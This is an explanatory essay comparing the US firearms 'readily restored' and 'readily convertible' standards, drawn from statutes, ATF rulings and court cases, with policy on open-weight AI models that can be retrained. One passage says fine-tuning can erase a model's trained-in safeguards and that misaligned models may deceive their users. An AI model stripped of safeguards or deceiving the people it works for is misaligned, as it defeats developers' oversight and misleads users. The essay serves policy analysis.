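# The "readily convertible" standard in US firearms law as a precedent for AI models that can be retrained into misalignment

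## What does US firearms law regulate when a gun can be converted, and why compare AI models?

US federal law regulates some guns for what a person could easily turn them into, as well as for what they do when sold. A starter pistol, which makes a bang at the beginning of a race, is legally a firearm because its owner could easily make it fire bullets. A broken machine gun is still legally a machine gun if someone could readily repair it. The statutes use different phrases for these two rules, with very different consequences, though people tend to call both "readily convertible".

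AI models raise a similar problem. A company can release a model that refuses dangerous requests and stays within the limits its developer set. But if the company publishes the model's weights, other people can download the model and retrain it, sometimes at little cost, until it behaves quite differently. A regulator then has to choose whether to judge the model as released or the model that someone could soon make from it. Legislators, regulators and judges have argued over this kind of choice in gun law for decades, so gun law is a natural place to look for a precedent.

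### Semiautomatic and automatic fire

Most modern pistols and many popular rifles are semiautomatic. After each shot, the gun loads the next round by itself, but the shooter must release the trigger and pull it again to fire. An automatic weapon can keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger down.

Federal law defines a machine gun by how its trigger works, so a high rate of fire alone does not make a gun a machine gun. The Supreme Court applied this definition in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a case about bump stocks, which help the owner of a semiautomatic rifle work the trigger so fast that the rate of fire approaches that of some machine guns. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to kill 58 people and wound more than 500. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that decides which legal category a weapon belongs to, then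 reversed its earlier view and declared bump stocks to be machine guns. Six of the nine justices held that ATF had no authority to do so, because the trigger still resets between shots and each shot needs its own action of the trigger. A rule that defines dangerous modifications by their mechanism can likewise fail to cover a product that gets nearly the same result by another mechanism.

### Three federal statutes

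Congress passed the National Firearms Act, the first federal statute on the firearms industry, in 1934, after the gang violence of the Prohibition years. The Act put a $200 tax on making or transferring a short list of weapons that Congress saw as particularly dangerous, and it required owners to register them (Diaz, 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*). The list included machine guns, silencers, and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns.

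In 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers and short-barrelled guns, which make up much of the list. In August 2026 James Wesley Hendrix, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that without a tax, Congress's power to tax could no longer justify the other requirements for those weapons. The ruling covered only the states, groups and members who had sued. By October 9 the Justice Department had moved to let more people buy such weapons without registering them, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026). Neither the tax cut nor the ruling applies to machine guns.

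The Gun Control Act of 1968 has a much wider reach. Congress adopted it shortly after the assassinations of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert F. Kennedy, having found that criminals could get untraceable guns too easily, often by mail order. The Act leaves ordinary guns legal and puts most of its paperwork on the seller. As the Act now stands, anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms needs a federal licence and must keep sales records. Makers and importers must put serial numbers on their guns, and dealers must run background checks before handing a gun to a private buyer. In *Bondi v. Vanderstok* (2025), the Supreme Court said these duties are meant to keep guns away from criminals and to let the police trace a gun found at a crime scene back through its sales.

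The two statutes also define "firearm" differently. In the 1934 Act it means only the weapons on the special list, while in the 1968 Act it means nearly every gun, including hunting rifles.

The third and harshest statute, the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986, added section 922(o) to the federal criminal code. That section makes it a crime for civilians to transfer or possess a machine gun made on or after May 19, 1986. Civilians may still own older registered machine guns under the tax and registration rules, but the civilian supply cannot grow.

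The federal ban on machine guns is in force, but federal judges disagree about whether it should be. On April 30, 2026, the judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, voted 10 to 7 not to rehear a decision that had upheld it. Two of the ten said they would be willing to consider a challenge to the ban in future, as Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Signals Interest in Challenge to Machine-Gun Ban* (2026) reported. On November 4, the same court voted 9 to 8 against sending a new challenge straight to the full court, in *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026). Judge Andrew Oldham, who dissented, sees no historical justification for banning machine guns and doubts that Congress's power over interstate commerce allows the ban. His arguments concern whether Congress may ban machine guns at all, not what counts as a machine gun.

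### The routes into the machine gun definition

The definition sits, oddly for a weapons ban, in the tax title of federal law, at section 5845(b) of the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*. An object can meet it in any of these ways:

1. The weapon shoots automatically, meaning that it fires more than one shot, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger".
2. The weapon is "designed to shoot" in that way.
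3. The weapon "can be readily restored" to shoot in that way.
4. The object is the frame or receiver of such a weapon, the piece that houses the firing mechanism.
5. The object is a single part that its maker designed and intended "solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun.
6. The object is a combination of parts with the same design and purpose.
7. One person possesses or controls a combination of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun.

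Only the first of these depends on what a gun does today. The others depend on its design, its past or its potential, and are easy to confuse with one another.

ATF applies "designed to shoot" to weapons designed to fire automatically and to some guns that have never done so but have features that make the change simple. "Readily restored" concerns a gun that cannot fire automatically in its present state. *What Are “Firearms” Under the NFA?*, a chapter of ATF's handbook on the 1934 Act, explains that such a gun qualifies if replacing missing or defective parts would restore automatic fire. The chapter adds that courts have found the test met even when the work takes some skill, tools and new parts.

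The clauses on parts go further because they apply even when there is no gun. Until 1986, the definition covered only combinations of conversion parts. That year Congress added single parts, in the same statute that banned new civilian machine guns. As a result, a conversion device small enough to hold between two fingers is legally a machine gun. The best-known example today is the pistol version, often called a switch.

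Under the last clause on the list, the legal status of a part can depend on what other parts its owner has. ATF describes kits and unfinished pieces that fall outside both Acts as sold, but that legally become a machine gun once one person possesses them together, even if that person never assembles them.

These clauses spread responsibility across manufacturers, sellers and users. The design clause applies mostly to manufacturers. The clause on single parts applies to anyone who makes, sells or carries the conversion device, but not to the maker of the host gun. The clause on assembled possession applies to the end user. None of them normally covers someone who owns an ordinary semiautomatic rifle and no conversion parts, even though such parts could turn the rifle into a machine gun.

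### "Restored" and "converted" are different words

The closest wording to "readily convertible" is in the Gun Control Act, which defines a firearm as a weapon that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition names one example, a starter gun. The machine gun definition does not use the phrase "readily convertible".

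A starter gun fires blanks, and its maker has deliberately blocked the barrel, so it doesn't fire bullets and isn't designed to. Yet the statute explicitly covers it. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Vanderstok* that a starter gun counts only because someone can readily convert it. The Court cited an earlier case in which the conversion took a person without specialised knowledge less than an hour, and it used this as a yardstick for kits of unassembled gun parts. ATF's *Gun Control Act Definitions*, a guide for importers, illustrates the conversion clause with a picture of a converted starter gun. ATF's regulations now list factors for deciding whether a conversion is quick and cheap enough to count as "ready".

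"Restore" is narrower than "convert" because it means returning a thing to an earlier state. A starter gun has never been able to fire bullets, and a rifle built as a semiautomatic has never been automatic. Even if someone could convert the rifle in an afternoon, "restored" would fit badly, and prosecutors or ATF would have to rely on another clause, such as the one on design or the ones on parts.

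Section 5845 uses two different phrases, and the choice seems deliberate. It uses "readily restored" for machine guns, rifles and shotguns, and a few paragraphs later "readily converted" for destructive devices, a class that includes most weapons with a bore wider than half an inch. The notes in the U.S. Code trace the section's present form to the 1968 public law that contains the Gun Control Act, so Congress had both phrases in front of it. This isn't proof, since legislators sometimes use synonyms, but a reader who swaps one phrase for the other is changing the law.

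The swap would matter in practice. In *Vanderstok* the challengers warned that a broad reading of the Gun Control Act would extend to the 1934 Act, and that ATF might then treat the receiver of an AR-15, one of the most common rifles in the country, as a machine gun because someone could convert it. Many Americans would become criminals for owning a rifle they had bought legally. The government told the justices that AR-15 receivers do not qualify. The Court agreed that its reasoning gave ATF no such power, and called the two Acts "different statutes passed at different times to address different problems using different language".

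Under federal law, the broad test of ready conversion mostly brings a product under duties such as licences, serial numbers and background checks. The near-total ban on civilian possession applies under the narrower test of ready restoration and the clauses on design and parts. Some states have recently moved away from this pattern by barring the sale of certain semiautomatic pistols because a conversion device fits them so easily. Anyone who cites "the readily convertible standard" as a model for other technologies ought to say which of these rules they mean, because a duty to keep records is very different from a ban on sale.

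### Models, weights and retraining

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Software sets these weights during training. It repeatedly runs the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only a small number of organisations can pay for it.

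Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of data. Developers do it routinely, and it is one of the main ways they turn a system that only continues a piece of text into an assistant that answers questions politely. It usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, because the model already has its general knowledge and skills. Fine-tuning can make a model more careful or more reckless, depending on the behaviour shown in the data.

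Who can retrain a model depends on who holds its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, and they can inspect the customer's data, refuse the job, or withdraw the retrained model later. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, then run and alter the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see what they do with it or recall the copies.

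Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or act within limits. Some are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These protect a closed model reasonably well because the developer runs them, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. Other safeguards are trained into the weights and are downloaded with them, but further training can weaken or erase them.

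Retraining can remove a model's safeguards or make it misaligned. A model without safeguards may still do exactly what its user asks, in which case the danger comes from the user. A misaligned model tends to pursue aims or behave in ways that its developer and users did not intend and would reject, such as deceiving the person it is working for. Someone who retrains a model to remove its safeguards may also cause some misalignment by accident. Neither change has to make the model more capable. Both affect what the model tends to do with abilities it already had, whereas a converted gun gains a new way of firing.

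AI models that can be retrained into misalignment raise a problem similar to that of convertible guns. A maker sells or publishes a product that is acceptable as it stands. Someone else then makes a change that takes little effort compared with building the product, and the result is something the law would have treated differently from the start. Congress punishes people who convert guns, but it also regulates conversion parts, sets of parts and certain designs. A legislature dealing with AI could likewise act against people who retrain models, against tools or data made for removing safeguards, or against the release of the model itself.

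The last of these is the most contentious, because it holds a developer responsible for what someone else might do later. Should the law judge a model that behaves well on release by how easily someone else can retrain it to behave badly?

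## How easy must a conversion be to count as "readily"?

Congress never defined "readily". Neither the 1934 Act nor the 1968 Act gives a number of minutes, a price or a level of skill, so judges worked out case by case how easy a restoration or conversion has to be. In 2022 ATF turned their answers into a regulation. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held parts of that regulation unconstitutional, partly because he thought nobody could tell from it what counts as "readily".

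### The restoration cases

"Readily" can be read broadly. Larry Smith had a Thompson submachine gun with its barrel welded shut. A former owner had registered it as unserviceable, but Smith had not registered it. The only witness on the point, a government firearms officer, testified that making the gun fire would take about an eight-hour working day in a properly equipped machine shop. The trial judge called readiness "a matter of judgment" and found that a day's work still counted, given the Act's purpose. In *United States of America v. Larry Smith* (1973), three Eighth Circuit judges thought the evidence supported that finding and upheld the conviction. They did not consider the cost of such a machine shop or how many people know how to use one.

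Cost and skill mattered a great deal in *United States v. Seven Misc. Firearms* (Gasch, 1980). In 1978 ATF had seized seven items from the National Rifle Association's museum collection in Washington, and the government argued that four were machine guns. None could fire, because each had a plugged or welded barrel and lacked essential parts. Gasch, who tried the case without a jury, accepted the Association's evidence that making them fire would require an expert gunsmith and a shop with about $65,000 worth of tools. One rifle would take more than four hours if nothing went wrong, and another at least thirty. Some parts were not available in the United States, and a badly fitted barrel might make one of the rifles blow up and injure the shooter. Gasch held that work of this kind was not what Congress meant by "readily" and refused the forfeiture.

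The government had tried to overcome these difficulties with a demonstration in open court, where its expert fitted the museum's Colt rifle with parts from a working one in about three minutes. Gasch was not persuaded. The museum's Colt was a rare prototype, and anyone who already had a working one would have little reason to strip it for parts.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the fullest judicial account of "readily" in a case about a rifle that ATF had seized. A company had built the rifle from cut-up receivers of M-14s, the army's former standard rifle, and sold it as a semiautomatic. ATF's examiner estimated that restoring automatic fire would take about 45 minutes. The owner's expert estimated two to three hours with handmade parts, or four to six hours to the manufacturer's specifications. Because the government had won without a trial, the appeals court had to give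 the owner the benefit of the doubt, so it assumed six hours.

Moore (2006), in *United States of America v. One Trw, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle*, wrote for a two-judge majority that a rifle could still be "readily" restored if the work took six hours. She took "readily" to be a relative term that depends on the object. The process must be reasonably quick and easy, but need not be the quickest or easiest. In her example, most people would say that a car restored in ten hours for $500 was readily restored, but they wouldn't say that of a skateboard. Oddly, this implies that the more complicated a weapon is, the more work its restoration can take while the weapon still counts as a machine gun.

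Judge Griffin dissented. He thought it defied common sense to call four to six hours of an expert gunsmith's time quick and easy, and he would have rejected *Smith* as well. He preferred a Florida trial court's 1999 definition, which was based on what a reasonably skilled worker could do with common tools, without the resources of a master machinist. He also cited legislative history from 1968 indicating that "only a simple mechanical operation" should be necessary.

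| Case | Weapon | Time | Tools, skill and parts | Readily restorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth Circuit, 1973 | Thompson submachine gun, barrel welded shut | About 8 hours | Properly equipped machine shop | Yes |
| Gasch, 1980 | Experimental Springfield rifle | More than 4 hours | Master gunsmith, $65,000 of tools, no known source for a barrel | No |
| Gasch, 1980 | Experimental Harrington and Richardson rifle | At least 30 hours | Expert gunsmith, $65,000 of tools, rare parts | No |
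| Gasch, 1980 | Colt prototype | About 3 minutes | Parts from a working Colt | No |
| Moore, 2006 | Rifle built from cut-up M-14 receivers | 6 hours, assumed | Gunsmith with machine tools, necessary parts present | Yes |

Conversion time alone does not explain which weapons qualified. The Thompson qualified even though converting it took a working day, whereas the Colt did not qualify at three minutes. Moore distinguished the museum pieces by their missing parts, the cost of the tools and the risk that the work would wreck the gun or hurt the shooter.

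Procedure probably mattered too. In *Smith* the appeal judges only reviewed a trial judge's finding of fact. In the M-14 case the government only had to show probable cause, and then the owner had to prove that the rifle was not a machine gun. In the museum case Gasch heard the experts himself and believed the owner's. Another judge might have believed the government's experts and ruled differently on the same rifles.

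The judges also disagreed about "restored", which some courts read nearly as broadly as "converted". Gasch read it as a return to a former condition, so a piece that its maker had finished as a display item had no former condition to return to. ATF's rulings of the early 1980s likewise used the term for weapons that had once fired automatically. But Moore held that restoring something does not have to mean returning it to an earlier state, and cited other courts that had applied the term to rifles sold as semiautomatics. She added that her reading was not essential, since the M-14 parts had once belonged to an automatic weapon. Griffin replied that the majority's reading might cover even a single-shot gun, if a technician were clever enough to make it automatic.

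Courts have continued to cite *United States v. Smith*. In *United States v. Dodson*, the court read *Smith* and the M-14 case to mean that a conversion can count as "readily" done even if it takes up to a full day's work with standard machine-shop tools. The gun in *Dodson* fell well within that standard, since converting it took only 90 minutes and widely available parts.

### ATF's eight factors

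For decades this case law mattered mainly to owners of old or altered machine guns. It began to matter to a much larger market when companies started selling kits and nearly finished frames that buyers could make into guns at home. The sellers treated these products as ordinary goods, with no serial numbers or background checks, and police could not trace the "ghost guns" made from them. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), ATF counted about 45,240 suspected home-made guns recovered from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021.

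ATF's *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022) extended the rules on licences, serial numbers and records to kits and unfinished frames that someone can readily complete. The rule did not stop people from making guns for their own use or require them to add serial numbers to those guns.

The rule's definition of "readily", in section 478.11 of the federal firearms regulations, follows Moore's opinion almost word for word. It describes a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the most so. It then sets out the eight factors that she had collected from earlier cases:

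1. Time is how long the work takes. Courts have accepted two minutes and eight hours as ready. Gasch rejected twelve hours for a rocket pistol, though that pistol also lacked ammunition, which nobody made any more.
2. Ease is how difficult the work is. A long job can be simple, and a short one can be delicate.
3. Expertise is the knowledge and skill that the work demands. The definition leaves open whose skill counts. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, took account of a defendant's own experience in converting guns. The Justice Department's *Kelly v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court, took up whether a judge could rely on what a person with relevant technical expertise could readily do.
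4. Equipment means the tools that the work requires. A machine shop did not help Smith, but the $65,000 shop helped the museum.
5. Parts availability covers whether the work needs extra parts and how easily someone can get them. In 1993 the Sixth Circuit held that a gun was readily restorable despite a missing part, because the part was on the open market.
6. Expense is what the work costs. In a Connecticut case of 1973, replacement parts cost $15 and assembly took an hour, which the court accepted as ready.
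7. Scope is how much of the object has to change. It can point the other way from ease, as when someone swaps most of a gun's parts in a few minutes.
8. Feasibility concerns whether the work would damage or destroy the object, or make it malfunction. The owner's expert in the M-14 case warned that handmade parts might malfunction, and this is one reason why the court used the slower estimate.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for any factor and assigns no weights, and ATF may consider factors that are not on the list. It may also consider the templates, tools, instructions and advertising that go with a product, so the same piece of metal can be a regulated receiver when sold with a guide and unregulated when sold alone. The rule excludes raw material, such as an unformed block of metal, and can cover an object only if it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon.

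ATF took most of these factors from cases about restoring machine guns under the 1934 Act and applied them to ordinary guns under the 1968 Act. Defense Distributed (2025), a company that sells gun kits and unfinished parts, objected in a court brief to this "mishmash" of precedents, a word it took from Judge Oldham of the Fifth Circuit. The objection has some merit because Congress used different phrases in the two Acts. But both phrases contain "readily", and a court interpreting that word for the first time in a kit case would probably still ask about time, tools and skill.

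### What the Supreme Court decided about kits

Gun owners, advocacy groups and kit companies sued. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit agreed that ATF had acted against the will of Congress. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in *Bondi v. Vanderstok* in March 2025.

The challengers had attacked the rule on its face, asking the courts to strike it down as a whole before ATF applied it to a particular product. The Court asked whether the rule conflicted with the Gun Control Act in every application, so a single kit that the Act plainly covered was enough to defeat the challenge. The Court therefore didn't have to decide how difficult a conversion can be and still count as "readily" done.

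The decision rested on Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained all the components of a Glock-style pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public videos.

The Act's conversion clause applies only to a "weapon", so Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote for the majority, first had to explain how a box of parts could be one. He reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured thing before it is complete, as when a writer calls a draft her novel or a shopper calls a flat-packed IKEA product a table. Similarly, he concluded, a kit that someone can turn into a pistol in minutes, and that has no other obvious use, is already a weapon. He also found the kit readily convertible, because converting it took no more effort than converting the starter guns that the Act expressly covers. Gorsuch applied similar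 reasoning to the kit's unfinished frame, which needed only a few minutes of work. But he accepted that some kits may be so incomplete or so laborious to assemble that nobody could fairly call them weapons.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that a collection of parts is not yet a weapon and an unfinished frame is not yet a frame. Congress included "may readily be converted" in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames and receivers, and Thomas thought ATF had no authority to add it. He also saw no limit to an argument based on how people name unfinished things. Justice Samuel Alito objected that the majority applied a very demanding standard for facial challenges even though the parties had not argued over which standard was right.

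Thomas's point about limits helps explain the fear that ATF would go after AR-15s. The machine gun definition covers receivers, so if a receiver that needs a little more work is already a receiver, an AR-15's receiver might be an unfinished machine gun receiver. In 1980, the government argued before Gasch that the intact receivers of the museum's rifles were machine guns by themselves. He pointed out that a semiautomatic army carbine and its automatic successor had identical receivers, so the government's theory would make the semiautomatic a machine gun. The Court in *Vanderstok* confined its reasoning to the 1968 Act, so that opinion doesn't threaten AR-15 owners, but it does not settle what an unfinished receiver is under the 1934 Act.

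### The Texas ruling of August 2026

*Vanderstok* was about what Congress had authorised, and both sides agreed that it left open whether the rule was constitutional. The case went back to Reed O'Connor, the chief judge of a federal trial court in Texas. On August 17, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*, he ruled for the company and the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group, on two constitutional grounds.

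O'Connor held that the challenged provisions were too vague under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. A rule that carries penalties must let people know what it forbids and must not leave officials free to enforce it as they like. According to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*, the main reasons were that ATF's list of factors is open-ended, the rule doesn't fix how to weigh them, and the test, in O'Connor's view, ends in "guesswork and intuition". He also found "clearly identifiable" too vague, because an object becomes regulated at some unknown point between a block of metal and a finished gun. *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era "Frame or Receiver" Rule* (2026), from NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, quotes his finding that the matter is left "to the subjective determination of the ATF".

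The other ground was the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Since the Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision in 2022, a government that restricts conduct covered by the amendment has to show that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. O'Connor noted that the parties did not seem to dispute that the amendment covers making and repairing one's own guns. The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder as historical parallels. He rejected both because those laws were meant to prevent accidents, whereas the 2022 rule is meant to help police trace guns and to keep guns from people who are barred from having them. He also found that private gunmaking was common in early America.

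The government won on the claims that ATF had broken the rules of administrative procedure. *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case* reports that O'Connor rejected the test ATF wrote but accepted that the agency had adequately explained its change of position by pointing to new technology and crime data.

His injunction stops the government from enforcing the challenged parts of sections 478.11 and 478.12(c) only against Defense Distributed, the Foundation and the Foundation's current and future members, and only for four of the company's products: an unfinished pistol frame, a build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. The rule still applies to everyone else. The injunction does not affect the Gun Control Act, including the words "may readily be converted", or the separate regulations under the 1934 Act, in which ATF defined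 "readily" identically.

Josh C reports that the Justice Department kept defending the rule until O'Connor ruled, even though President Trump had ordered a review of Biden-era gun regulations in February 2025. After the ruling, Everytown Law, which litigates for gun control, expected an appeal, while Gun Owners of America urged the department not to file one. In September, commentators were still describing Fifth Circuit review as a possibility.

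The Fifth Circuit would be a fairly friendly court for the challengers. In *United States of America v. Jeremiah Micah Deare*, decided on November 19, 2026, a divided panel there held that the Second Amendment's text covers the sale of guns. It sent a challenge to the federal licensing requirement back to the trial court, which had thought the amendment irrelevant to licences and sales records. The 2022 rule extends the same licensing and record-keeping duties to kits.

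Supporters of gun control have also challenged ATF's handling of unfinished frames, and they too have failed. *Ninth Circuit Tosses Gun Controllers' Lawsuit Against ATF* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in August the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit that California and Giffords, a gun-control group, had brought over the frame rule.

### Fair warning against evasion

One argument for a sharper test is that people can go to prison for selling regulated kits without a licence or, under the 1934 Act, for keeping an unregistered gun that is too easy to restore. They need to know in advance whether the law covers what they have, and after fifty years of cases a lawyer still could not tell them whether a conversion that takes ten hours counts as "readily". Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, quotes Stephen Halbrook, a gun-rights lawyer, on a 1998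 case against the city of Columbus. The Sixth Circuit held there that "may be readily assembled", in a local weapons ordinance, did not tell a person of average intelligence which combinations of parts it covered. Eight years later the same court applied "readily restored" to the M-14 without raising that concern. Glock has since challenged Connecticut's law on convertible pistols as vague.

ATF's defenders can reply that a precise line would be easy to evade. Defense Distributed's unfinished pistol frames are called "80%" frames, a trade term for parts that stop just short of what sellers regard as a finished frame. If the law set the limit at one hour, a company could leave enough work undone that its kit took 70 minutes, and buyers would hardly mind. The limit would also become outdated, because better home machines and online videos can cut the time for a job without any change in the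 product. A list of factors lets ATF look at the whole product, including the instructions, and makes it risky to design a product to fall just short of the standard.

Some features of the law reduce the problem of notice. Under the 2022 rule, anyone can ask ATF whether an item or kit is a firearm before making it. This helps companies more than hobbyists, and it leaves the decision with the officials whose discretion is part of the complaint. In *Vanderstok*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that gun makers had complied with the Act for decades without apparent confusion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that several of the offences require a wilful violation, but he thought a defendant charged without proof of wilfulness might have a fair-notice defence.

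Halbrook makes a similar point about machine guns. Since *Staples v. United States* (1994), prosecutors have had to prove that the owner knew about the features that made the weapon illegal. This protects people who do not know that their gun can fire automatically, but it does much less for someone who knows that restoring the gun would take six hours and cannot tell whether that counts as "readily".

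O'Connor's reasoning is hard to limit to ATF's list. If eight factors without a threshold are too vague, the statute's bare word "readily", with no factors, looks worse. Yet many laws use terms such as "reasonable" and "substantial" without attaching a number. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law as too vague, but said it did not doubt laws that apply a qualitative standard to what someone actually did. A test of how long a particular kit takes to build, with which tools and at what cost, seems closer to the laws the Court accepted, because an expert can measure those things. O'Connor's objection is stronger for a half-shaped casting sold without tools or instructions, because the answer may depend on what the buyer already owns and knows.

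## Which gun designs did federal regulators class as machine guns?

Most of the arguments over hours, tools and skill concerned old machine guns or unfinished kits. In the early 1980s ATF also had to classify new semiautomatic pistols and carbines that an owner could make automatic with a small change. As ATF understood the word, nobody could "restore" these guns to automatic fire, because they had never fired automatically. ATF still classed several of them as machine guns, under the clause on weapons "designed to shoot" automatically.

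### The rulings of 1982 and 1983

In Ruling 82-2, ATF classed the KG-9 as a machine gun. The KG-9, made by the Florida company Interdynamic, was a 9-millimetre pistol that fired one shot for each pull of the trigger. It had features that sporting guns normally lack, and a simple change to the part that limited it to semiautomatic fire would let it fire automatically.

ATF applied "readily restorable" only to weapons that had previously fired automatically. It read "designed to shoot" to cover weapons that had never fired automatically but had features that made automatic fire possible by "simple modification or elimination of existing component parts".

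In Ruling 82-8, ATF (1982) applied the same reading to the SM10 and SM11A1 pistols and the SAC carbine. ATF said it had "reexamined" these guns, which suggests that it had looked at them before and changed its mind. In Ruling 83-5, ATF (1983) extended the reading to the YAC STEN MK II, a semiautomatic copy of the Sten, a British submachine gun of the Second World War. The wording of this ruling was slightly narrower, referring to "specific machinegun design features".

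The obvious objection is that Interdynamic had given the KG-9 a part to prevent automatic fire, so in ordinary English the pistol was designed not to shoot automatically. ATF looked at the gun's characteristics instead of its maker's purpose, which came close to applying a conversion clause that Congress had not written for complete machine guns. In ATF's favour, "designed to shoot" has to cover something that "shoots" does not, and building a gun around a submachine gun's mechanism, with one easily altered part to prevent automatic fire, is also a design choice.

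### Identical guns on either side of a date

ATF exempted existing guns from Rulings 82-2 and 82-8. It could do so because the machine gun definition is in the tax title of federal law, and tax law lets officials limit the retroactive effect of their rulings. Without such a limit, a ruling also applies to items people already own.

| Ruling | Object | Clause ATF relied on | ATF spared objects made before |
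|---|---|---|---|
| 81-4 | Auto sear, a conversion device for AR-15-type rifles | Combination of conversion parts | November 1, 1981 |
| 82-2 | KG-9 pistol | Designed to shoot | January 19, 1982 |
| 82-8 | SM10 and SM11A1 pistols, SAC carbine | Designed to shoot | June 21, 1982 |
| 83-5 | YAC STEN MK II carbine | Designed to shoot | No cut-off date |

ATF therefore treated a KG-9 made on January 18, 1982, as an ordinary pistol and one made the next day as a machine gun, although both were equally easy to convert. The cutoff dates protected people who had bought their guns in good faith and meant ATF did not have to recover the guns. But they also left in circulation guns that ATF considered too easy to convert. TheGunMag, the magazine of the Second Amendment Foundation, describes the exempt guns as "highly sought after".

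Owners of the later guns could not easily comply with the law, because someone who already has an unregistered weapon of this kind cannot register it, as ATF (2009) explained in its handbook on the 1934 Act. Classification as a machine gun also became more restrictive after ATF wrote the rulings. In 1982 a manufacturer could still register a new machine gun, pay the tax and sell it to a civilian, but since the 1986 ban manufacturers have been unable to sell civilians any design that meets the same test.

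### York and S.W. Daniel

William York, who made the Sten copies, fared worst because Ruling 83-5 had no cut-off date. ATF told him to recall the guns he had sold and wrote to his customers asking them to return the guns. York sued and lost in the Tenth Circuit in *York v. Secretary of Treasury* (1985).

York argued that ATF had left alone other guns that were just as convertible. ATF replied that those guns had not been designed to fire automatically, and that converting them took substantial alteration or new parts. An ATF officer called York's gun a "manipulation" of the original Sten's parts, not a redesign. York offered no evidence against this, and his lawyer conceded that there was no way to show the gun could not be converted.

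He also complained that ATF had decided without hearing from him first. The judges thought the risk of error was low because the decision rested on engineering data, and they noted that he had ignored ATF's request for a sample. They would have given him a hearing afterwards if he had claimed that ATF had got the facts wrong.

*York* is weaker support for ATF today than it was in 1985, because the judges gave "great deference" to the agency's reading of the statute and asked only whether it was plainly wrong. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. In that year's bump-stock case, the Court did not defer to ATF's reading of the machine gun definition.

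A trial judge also gave jurors ATF's reading of "designed," almost word for word, in the case the Eleventh Circuit reviewed in *S.W. Daniel, Inc. v. United States* (1987). The company wanted a refund of taxes, at $400 per gun, on 168 guns that the government had treated as machine guns. It lost, and argued on appeal that the judge's instruction stretched the statute.

The appeals court upheld the instruction based on the last clause of the definition, which covers any combination of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, rather than the words "designed to shoot". The judges gave the example of a machine gun that needs parts A, B and C. If a gun contains A, B, C and D, and its owner can simply take out D, the owner already has all the parts of a machine gun. The same is true if the gun contains A, B and E, and a simple modification turns E into C.

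This reasoning is neat, but it extends the last clause well beyond ATF's own examples, which involve a rifle or a kit together with separate parts. The court applied the clause to a complete gun that someone would have to alter. The jurors had found that people would convert these guns only "in extreme cases and by skilled individuals". Skill is one of the eight factors ATF now uses to assess "readily", but the judges held that the frequency or likelihood of conversion was irrelevant under the last clause. They did not decide whether ATF had read "designed" correctly.

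### Regulating the conversion part

ATF's other method was to regulate the part that converts a gun instead of the gun. In Ruling 81-4, it classed a device called an auto sear as a machine gun by itself. Adding the sear to certain AR-15-type rifles built with some internal parts from the military's M16 made them fire automatically. The sear qualified as a combination of conversion parts because it was assembled from several pieces. A one-piece device might not have been covered until 1986, when Congress extended the definition to single parts.

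The word "solely" in that amendment excludes parts that also have an ordinary use. ATF's handbook gives the example of a military carbine made in semiautomatic and automatic versions. Parts that serve only automatic fire make up a conversion kit, which is classed as a machine gun, but parts also suitable for the semiautomatic version do not.

The exemption for sears made before November 1981 is limited and legally uncertain. ATF warns that an old sear still counts as a machine gun if its owner also has certain M16 parts. The firearms lawyer Cleckner writes in *ATF Ruling 81-4* (updated September 2026) that several courts have denied that ATF had the power to exempt the old sears, although they still seem to be exempt in practice. ATF used the same tax provision to exempt the older KG-9s and SM10s, so their owners may also depend on ATF's continued restraint.

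This division between guns and parts explains why an ordinary AR-15 is not a federal machine gun. ATF's reading of "designed" covers guns that become automatic when someone alters or removes an existing part, but it does not mention guns that need a new part. When ATF found AR-15-type rifles that makers had assembled with M16 parts, it told owners to replace those parts with standard semiautomatic ones and did not object to the AR-15 design itself.

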